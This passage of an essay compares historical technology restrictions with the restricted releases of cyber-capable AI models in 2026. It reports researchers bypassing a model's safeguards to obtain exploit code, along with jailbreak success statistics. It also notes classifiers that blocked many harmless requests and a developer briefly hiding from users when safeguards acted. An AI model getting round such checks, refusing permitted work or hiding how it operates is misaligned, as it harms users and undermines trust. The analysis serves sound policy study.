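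This gap is not a reliable measure of what the treaty achieved, because the forecasts may have been too pessimistic. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of forecasts and found them generally too pessimistic, especially those by independent experts. Early analysts concentrated on which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. They also exaggerated the Soviet arsenal. A 1957 US intelligence estimate predicted up to 500 deployed Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when the true figure was four. But analysts were sometimes too optimistic. Five days before the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, a US report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

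Many countries had their own reasons to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, said in a talk reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine that Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes early because of the expense, and Argentina and Brazil once the Cold War ended. Yusuf also credits the superpowers, which protected some allies and threatened to punish some states that sought weapons. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, disputes the common assumption that history leads to ever more nuclear states. South Africa, for example, built six weapons and then dismantled them. The treaty probably helped by reassuring countries about their neighbours' intentions, but nobody can say how many states it stopped. The difficulty of making the material for a weapon would have discouraged some of them anyway.

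Controls on nuclear technology also failed several times. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors checked its declared sites. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Libya bought a weapon design as well as centrifuge parts, but never produced the material for a bomb. Secrecy had not kept the design from Libya, but the difficulty of producing the material gave other governments time to act.

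Safeguards have limited civilian nuclear power fairly little, because countries can run reactors under inspection. Reactor fuel usually contains only 3% to 5% uranium-235, so a state can use nuclear power without having weapons-grade material. This separates civilian from military use less than it appears to, since enriching uranium to 5% takes more than two thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. Winter and Bullock attribute deaths from air pollution to excessive nuclear regulation, but those deaths result mostly from domestic safety rules, not from safeguards.

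The political drawbacks have been greater, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to the rest. The nuclear powers have cut their arsenals greatly since the 1980s, but the nine nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). A conference to review the treaty ended without agreement in May 2026, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran. The treaty remains in force, although any member can withdraw with three months' notice.

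Governments can relax export rules or dismantle warheads, so much of nuclear policy is reversible. They can't make people forget how to enrich uranium.

### Cryptography

Cryptography protects bank transfers and private messages, but it can also hide the plans of spies and criminals. Until late 1996, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition for export purposes. During the 1990s, companies could easily get permission to export many mass-market products only if the products used keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer testing a billion a second would try them all in about 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key, the same computer would need about 10²² years. So the government allowed foreigners to have encryption that US intelligence agencies could break.

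The restriction slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, since companies such as Netscape shipped a browser with weaker encryption abroad, but it failed to keep the method from anyone determined to have it. Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone abroad could scan into a computer. Programmers in other countries could also write their own software from published mathematics. The version of Netscape that was legal to export gave little protection. In 1995 a French student broke one of its 40-bit keys in eight days with about 120 workstations.

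Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and federal judges ruled in 1996 and 1999 that source code was protected speech. By then American companies were complaining that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online commerce needed strong encryption. In January 2000 the government lifted most of its export controls on encryption.

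But the weak encryption outlasted the rule. Many servers continued to support "export-grade" keys so that they could communicate with old software. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which works as follows:

1. A browser asks a website for a secure connection with strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the same network alters the request so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
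3. The server replies with a weak 512-bit key.
4. A bug in the browser makes it accept the weak key, although it never requested one.
5. The attacker works out the matching secret key, for about $100 of rented computing power, and can then read or alter the traffic.

Servers often reused the same weak key for a long time, so an attacker might need to break it only once. When researchers announced the flaw, more than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade keys. Two months later, Adrian and colleagues (2015) described a related attack, Logjam, on another method of agreeing keys in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It affected 8.4% of the million most popular domains that used encrypted connections. After a week of preparatory computation, the team could break most vulnerable connections in about a minute each.

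Fifteen years after the government had lifted most of the rule, both attacks put Americans at risk as well as the foreigners it had targeted. Nobody has documented large-scale theft through either flaw, so the damage may have been small. But the example shows that repealing a restriction doesn't necessarily reverse its effects. After the government changed the law in a day, engineers still had to find and remove the weak option from servers and browsers around the world.

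### Pathogen research

The best-known pause in biology began in 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that a modified bacterium might spread a cancer gene or antibiotic resistance. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with physical and biological precautions matched to the estimated danger, and to keep deferring the most hazardous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

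Scientists respected the pause, as far as anyone knows, and it delayed research by less than a year in most cases. Few laboratories could do the work, they depended on a small number of public funders, and they expected to be allowed to continue. Asilomar is therefore the best example here of a reversible precaution that caused little delay. It is weaker evidence that restriction prevents disasters, because the experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared.

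The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was harder to settle. The virus rarely spreads between people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Officials considered giving the full papers only to scientists with a legitimate need, but a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. The board then reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case. Both papers appeared in full that year.

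Flu researchers also paused this kind of experiment for a year. Supporters said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious disease institute, argued that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against such work, replies in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that nobody had compared the risks with the benefits before the experiments began. He adds that virologists had never predicted a pandemic, and that a coronavirus caused the next one after the H5N1 experiments.

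Researchers' estimates of the risk differed enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby put the chance of such research starting a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year a laboratory did it. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would cause one less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more than three million times as high as Fouchier's figure. Regulators cannot usefully average two such estimates, and the dispute shows that deep uncertainty about catastrophe isn't unique to AI.

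In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible. It soon exempted several projects, including some on MERS, for which there was no vaccine. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review, but officials sent only a handful of projects through it. Because the pause controlled only federal funding, it was easy to reverse and could not bind laboratories funded privately or by other countries.

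### The US funding ban of 2026

President Trump returned to the subject with an executive order in May 2025. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, agencies suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis. Suspending tuberculosis research fits poorly with the aim of preventing a pandemic, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

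The order led to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work that could cause significant harm to society and has at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Projects that might produce such an outcome need approval from a new independent review body. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls this the first explicit prohibition on such research.

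The new rules address one weakness of earlier policies, which relied mostly on lists of dangerous organisms. These lists were clear but missed anything new. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) points out that the new definition could cover any biological agent, so institutions have to evaluate all their life sciences research. A researcher who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years, and this penalty may well lead cautious universities to abandon harmless projects too.

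The definition also contains two ideas familiar from the debate about worst-case rules. A danger counts as potential only if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", much as Gardiner required threats to be realistic. Reviewers must also weigh possible medical benefits against the possible harm, according to a footnote. Officials therefore still have to make a rough cost-benefit judgement to decide what the ban covers, even though it sounds absolute.

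Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told the same Chinese outlet's source that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks its aim is to frighten people away from all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology says that closing down these broad categories of research would hamper responses to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's strategy chief would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and training.

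Supporters dispute that much would be lost. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson (2026) challenges defenders of the research to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that dangerous gain-of-function work helped to develop. He distinguishes this work from ordinary research on natural viruses, which he considers essential. The challenge is fair, but basic research often contributes indirectly, and banning a whole category also rules out results that nobody has thought of yet. How much is lost will depend on how broadly agencies interpret the definition, and they don't expect to begin implementing the policy until mid-November 2026.

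Even a well-enforced ban would leave gaps. The government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. It also exempts purely computational research unless foreign entities of concern are involved. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), an interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology instead.

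Screening of synthetic DNA orders may close part of that last gap. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes DNA suppliers as the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. From October 13, 2026, a US standard will call for suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble a known threat. As of early October, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

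### Mirror life

Biologists have also proposed restricting mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the natural predators of bacteria might be unable to digest it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through the environment with little to stop it.

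The authors thought mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments. They recommended that nobody create it unless new evidence showed it would be safe. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had previously worked towards it, and they believed no one was still trying to make mirror bacteria. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist and co-author, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that an accidental escape could devastate the whole world.

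Worst-case planning suits mirror bacteria unusually well. The case comes fairly close to meeting Rawls's conditions, because the probability is unknown, the worst outcome is intolerable, and society would give up little by not creating them. No industry depends on them yet, and Collingridge thought technologies were easiest to control at this early stage. The possible benefits come mainly from smaller mirror molecules, which chemists can produce without making a living organism. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they might make longer-lasting drugs.

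The disagreement is mostly about where research should stop. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, says mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He and others consider a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature, as MIT Technology Review reported in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, would be a particularly hard case because it could make useful drugs much more cheaply but would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. A ban on finished organisms alone may come too late, but banning every step towards them would give up much more, including cheaper drugs.

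Since the warning, scientists have held meetings in Paris and Manchester, and the US National Academies have published the proceedings of a workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, followed by regulation of the key enabling technologies after more discussion. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls for the US government to start work on laws and treaties at once, because these take a long time. It treats medical countermeasures as a limited fallback, since vaccines might protect some people but could hardly protect forests and farmland.

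The funding ban of July 2026 explicitly covers creating mirror organisms, but no government has outlawed it. Restraint has held so far with little effort, but this is weak evidence that it works, because nobody can make a mirror organism yet. It will be tested if mirror ribosomes become profitable and a mirror cell is only a few steps away.

### Genetically modified crops

Critics of precaution often cite genetically modified (GM) crops in response to such cases, because they think governments gave up large benefits to avoid a danger that never appeared. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize. Castro and McLaughlin criticise the slow approvals in Africa. Governments there and in Asia delayed partly because they feared losing exports to Europe.

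There is substantial evidence that restricting genetically modified (GM) crops has meant losing benefits. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22%, reduced pesticide use by 37% and increased farmers' profits by 68%, with larger gains in developing countries. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that food from existing GM crops was less safe than other food.

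The best-known example is golden rice, which contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of this vitamin blinds and kills many children in poor countries. *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that delays in India alone had caused the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after campaigners argued that the government had not shown the rice was safe.

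Other evidence makes it less clear how much was lost through precaution. The first golden rice, announced in 2000, contained too little beta-carotene to do much good, and breeders later struggled with poor yields. Some of the delay would have happened under any rules, so estimates that blame regulation for all of it are too high. The National Academies also found no evidence that GM crops had sped up the growth of average US yields. Widespread use of herbicide-tolerant crops encouraged herbicide-resistant weeds, a gradual and local harm.

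Precaution about GM crops was probably a harmful mistake in at least some countries. Lifting a ban doesn't restore the harvests or the eyesight that children lost while it was in force. The case is a strong reason not to restrict a useful technology for decades without revising the rules as evidence accumulates. It is less relevant to a short pause like Asilomar's, or to restricting mirror bacteria, which wouldn't deprive hungry people of food.

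### How frontier AI compares

Five features seem to account for much of the difference between the nuclear and cryptographic cases, and frontier AI shares some features with each:

| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Enhanced pathogens | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None beyond an ordinary computer | Laboratories, samples and synthetic DNA | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
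| Detectability | Fairly high | Very low | Low | High for large data centres, low for stolen or downloaded weights |
| Copying | Each weapon needs more material | Almost free | Organisms reproduce, and people can copy their genetic sequences | Almost free once someone has the weights |
| Number of actors | A few dozen capable states | Anyone who can program | Many laboratories | A few developers at the frontier, many more behind it |
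| Civilian value | Large and partly separable | Very large and inseparable | Disputed | Very large and mostly inseparable |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, find it more useful to compare AI to nuclear technology than to electricity or the printing press. They liken AI chips to uranium, and propose that governments track advanced chips, help companies protect model weights, and encourage them to block malicious requests much as DNA suppliers screen orders. They aim to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states, but expect the great powers to continue building AI and deter each other by threatening sabotage. Even if their plan worked, it would therefore, like the NPT, allow some countries what it denies to others.

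Chips are a bottleneck because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. If the computing power needed fell by two thirds a year, to use an invented rate, a capability that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, and a rule written for 10,000 chips would miss most of the projects that mattered. Controls on chips can therefore delay the spread of a capability, but probably can't prevent it for as long as controls on plutonium have.

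Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, thinks AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, because some failures could be catastrophic and irreversible. But models spread cheaply once their weights are public, so he suspects treaties may be too slow. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison as a basis for nonproliferation, and their point that AI lacks a physical bottleneck is surely right for a model that people can already download. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each fits on a one-terabyte drive, and a government has about as little chance of recalling it as it had of recalling PGP.

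Cryptography is a poor comparison for AI models before their release, though. One person could write PGP at home, but training a frontier model takes a data centre with a large electricity supply, which other governments can find. They would have more trouble discovering what it is used for. Highly enriched uranium dust in a supposedly civilian plant gives inspectors strong evidence of a violation, but the same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model and look the same from outside in either case.

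The small number of frontier developers also makes a voluntary pause more feasible than it was for encryption. Asilomar worked under similar conditions, but its participants competed for scientific credit and depended on public grants. AI developers compete for billions of dollars and answer to investors, and no single funder can make them all stop. A pause might still hold for a few months if each developer could verify that the others had paused.

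AI looks least like nuclear technology in its civilian uses. A country can generate electricity from uranium enriched to 5%, well below weapons grade, but a model's harmful and useful skills are much harder to separate. Export-grade cryptography was an attempt to give most people a safer, weaker version of a technology with the same problem, and it left them easier to attack. A developer who offers the public a weaker model runs a similar risk if the people defending hospitals and power grids have to use it too.

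## What restricted release of AI models achieved in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and later Google tried to avoid this risk by giving defenders the stronger models first. They let vetted organisations use the models' most dangerous hacking abilities to find and repair software flaws, but kept those abilities from the public. For a few weeks in June, the US government also decided who could use some of the models. There is now some evidence of what these restrictions achieved, although most of it comes from the companies.

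### Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. According to the company, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

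By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The Firefox result is probably the best evidence that early access helped, because Mozilla fixed the flaws it found and could compare the results with those from an earlier model.

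Progress was slower with open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and paid outside security firms to check the findings. Of 1,752 findings the model rated high or critical, 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% deserved the rating. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

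Anthropic (2026) tracks this work on a public dashboard. On May 22 it listed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, of which maintainers had patched 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list). By November 2 it listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches, so the patched share had risen from 6% to 12%. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The actual number of patched flaws is somewhat higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some of those will be false alarms.

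*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the Glasswing records after about five months. Garrity wrote it for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The dashboard listed 421 patches, but the detailed ledger listed 202. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This suggests that others, presumably including attackers, can find some of the same flaws without Anthropic's help.

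The security writer Bruce Schneier is harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he finds the low number of patches suspicious and objects that Anthropic withholds details and asks people to trust it. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic does publish a hash of each finding, a code computed from its details. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that the company hasn't changed those details, but not to check that the flaw was serious.

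Anthropic gave larger figures in October. Its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and partners and Anthropic together had found more than 33,000 high or critical ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the data came from only 33 organisations, which had released over 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed a different high or critical flaw, about 28% of those flaws had a patch. The real share could be higher, because companies can repair their own internal systems without releasing a patch, or lower, if many of the patches fixed minor flaws.

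Nobody can say how many attacks the programme prevented. There also seems to be no public count of how often vetted users leaked or misused their access, so it is hard to judge how well the vetting worked.

### Vetted access at OpenAI

OpenAI made its main model available to everyone but varied what it would do for different users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 got the standard safeguards. Security workers vetted by OpenAI got fewer refusals when analysing malware or testing patches. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as simulated attacks.

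OpenAI illustrated the levels with an already public flaw. The standard model refused to write code that exploited it. The same model wrote the code for a vetted defender, who might need it to check that a patch worked, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber would also run it against a live website. The model can't easily determine whether a user has permission to attack a given website, so at the highest level OpenAI relies heavily on choosing the right users and monitoring what they do. Vetting supplies some of the context that, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a model lacks when it processes a single request.

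GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer hacking requests than the public model, not to be much better at hacking. The restriction therefore affected ordinary users fairly little, since they lost some permissions but could use the same underlying skill for everything else. OpenAI said testers had already used GPT-5.5-Cyber to confirm serious flaws, but gave no figures.

### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

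On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that blocked most hacking requests and many harmless ones. Anthropic at first concealed from users when some of its safeguards were operating, and apologised after researchers complained (Fortune, 2026).

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

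The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers, including foreign ones, no help they could not already get from other models.

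Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others reached it too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The government could reply that a small bypass might be the first sign of a larger one. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a method that defeats all of a model's safeguards, although testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one in Fable 5 without success.

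On June 26 the government let a small group of US defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to about 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump had signed an order earlier that month setting up a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before the release of the most advanced models. OpenAI agreed to the limit but said this kind of approval should not become the long-term default.

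The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days without it. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The classifier's effects and the public's loss of access were the clearest results of the episode. Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, while attackers could still use the tools they already had.

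### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its safety framework, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Separately, it had stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It held back its largest training run until August 28.

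By September 1, OpenAI had stronger evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for release, and released it that month. At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions, with access for more defenders to follow. The public version refuses such work, and OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

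In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping an attacker, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, such as classifiers and stricter limits on suspicious accounts. Outsiders can't tell from the refusal rate how often an attacker would get past all of them.

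The delay to the public was short, with less than a month between OpenAI's warning and its decision that Astra was safe enough to release. OpenAI's own research was disrupted more. The company says that raising security in its research systems caused "great cost and delays", but it hasn't quantified either.

### Wider access since October

On October 6, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with another vetting scheme to form a programme with three tiers. The lowest tier covers defensive work and is open to many companies, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. The middle tier adds simulated attacks and admits only organisations. In the top tier, Anthropic and the US government jointly choose who may test systems such as power grids and flight controls.

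Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of how much the tiers matter. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated multistage cyber operations and five attempts at each. For an unvetted user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the defensive tier, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. In the middle tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The safeguards are evidently the main barrier keeping the public from using these skills, at least when nobody is trying to get around them. They also make the defensive tier much less useful to anyone who has to imitate a full attack.

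OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, at first to a handful of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were new. OpenAI reported all the flaws and the software's owners patched them, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026). Shao adds that Google has started a similar programme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

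If OpenAI's account is right, large, well-staffed projects can keep up with a volume of reports that many smaller ones can't. But after Mozilla fixed 271 flaws with Mythos Preview's help in the spring, a newer model still found 81 serious ones in the autumn, so one round of repairs evidently does not make software safe from the next model.

In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, with their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network. The network had much stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview had beaten in April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the public versions have safeguards. A typical successful run of the newer model took 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so the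 cost would hardly deter an attacker who obtained a similar model without safeguards.

### How much time restriction buys

Restricting a model's release works only until someone releases a similar model without restrictions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. In July, the AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for two models on cyber tasks. With a lag of four to seven months from April 7, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November. These dates are rough, because two models are a small sample and the lag may change.

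Defenders need to find each flaw, write a patch and get people to install it. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if the maintainers produce one sooner. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, though that average presumably leaves out the many flaws still unpatched. If researchers reported a flaw on May 7 and the maintainers took two weeks to patch it, users would have had until July 5 to install the patch, a month before the earliest date for an open-weight rival. If researchers reported a flaw on July 1 and the maintainers took the full 90 days, the 45 days for installation would have ended on November 13, three months after the earliest date and about a week after the latest.

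The lag is therefore long enough to protect against many individual flaws if someone starts on them promptly. But between May 22 and November 2, Anthropic reported about 21 open-source flaws a day, and maintainers patched only about three a day. On November 2 it also had nearly 33,000 unreported candidate findings, which would take more than four years to get through at 21 a day. Some are minor or mistaken, and Anthropic deals with the most serious first, but a head start of four to seven months is too short for all of this work.

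Companies repair their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, about 100 a day. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, so they got this benefit without the restricted model.

A developer can renew the head start by giving defenders each new model first, so that they would always work with a model several months ahead of anything attackers could download. This helps if defenders fix each batch of flaws before the next arrives. Otherwise their list of unrepaired flaws grows, and that list would be very valuable to a thief. For the open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 in May to about 4,500 in November.

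Attackers can use public models to find simpler flaws without waiting for an open-weight copy. They can also compare old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch repaired. A hospital that installs updates twice a year gains little from a patch that was ready in two weeks. For flaws that criminals are already exploiting, Anthropic aims to publish the details within seven days instead of 90.

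Too few people are available to check reports, write patches and install them, and more money for Mythos-class models would do little to change this. Anthropic has begun supporting a project that helps maintainers sort through reports. It would probably help if governments paid for much more of this work, whether or not developers restrict their models.

Restriction also gives a developer time to improve its safeguards. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April because no company had safeguards strong enough for such a model. It released Fable 5 two months later, having doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch. This pause mattered to the public at least as much as the patching did, since it ended with wide access to a stronger model.

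### Assuming the worst and counting the cost

Of these decisions, the export controls on Fable 5 came closest to following a worst-case rule. Officials acted on a possible danger, published no estimate of its likelihood and seem to have given little weight to what users would lose. This is an inference, because officials never fully explained their reasons and may have had evidence they could not share.

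Yet even maximin only weakly supports the order. If attackers could get the same help from other models, the worst outcome was about as bad with the order as without it. The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, which could have made the worst outcome slightly worse. This fits Sunstein's complaint that precautions create their own risks.

Anthropic also started from a bad case when it withheld Mythos Preview, but it tried to keep much of the benefit by sharing the model with defenders, and it said it would release similar models once it had better safeguards. The earlier release example suggests that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support such a delay. Suppose again that classifiers change the two outcomes of a general release from 100 and −1,000 to 97 and −300, and that each month of delay lowers the good outcome by about one unit. Waiting two months for the classifiers then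 gives 95 or −300, which is better than releasing immediately without them if p, the probability of the bad outcome, is above about 0.7%. Even someone who doubts most of the warnings about AI could accept a probability that high.

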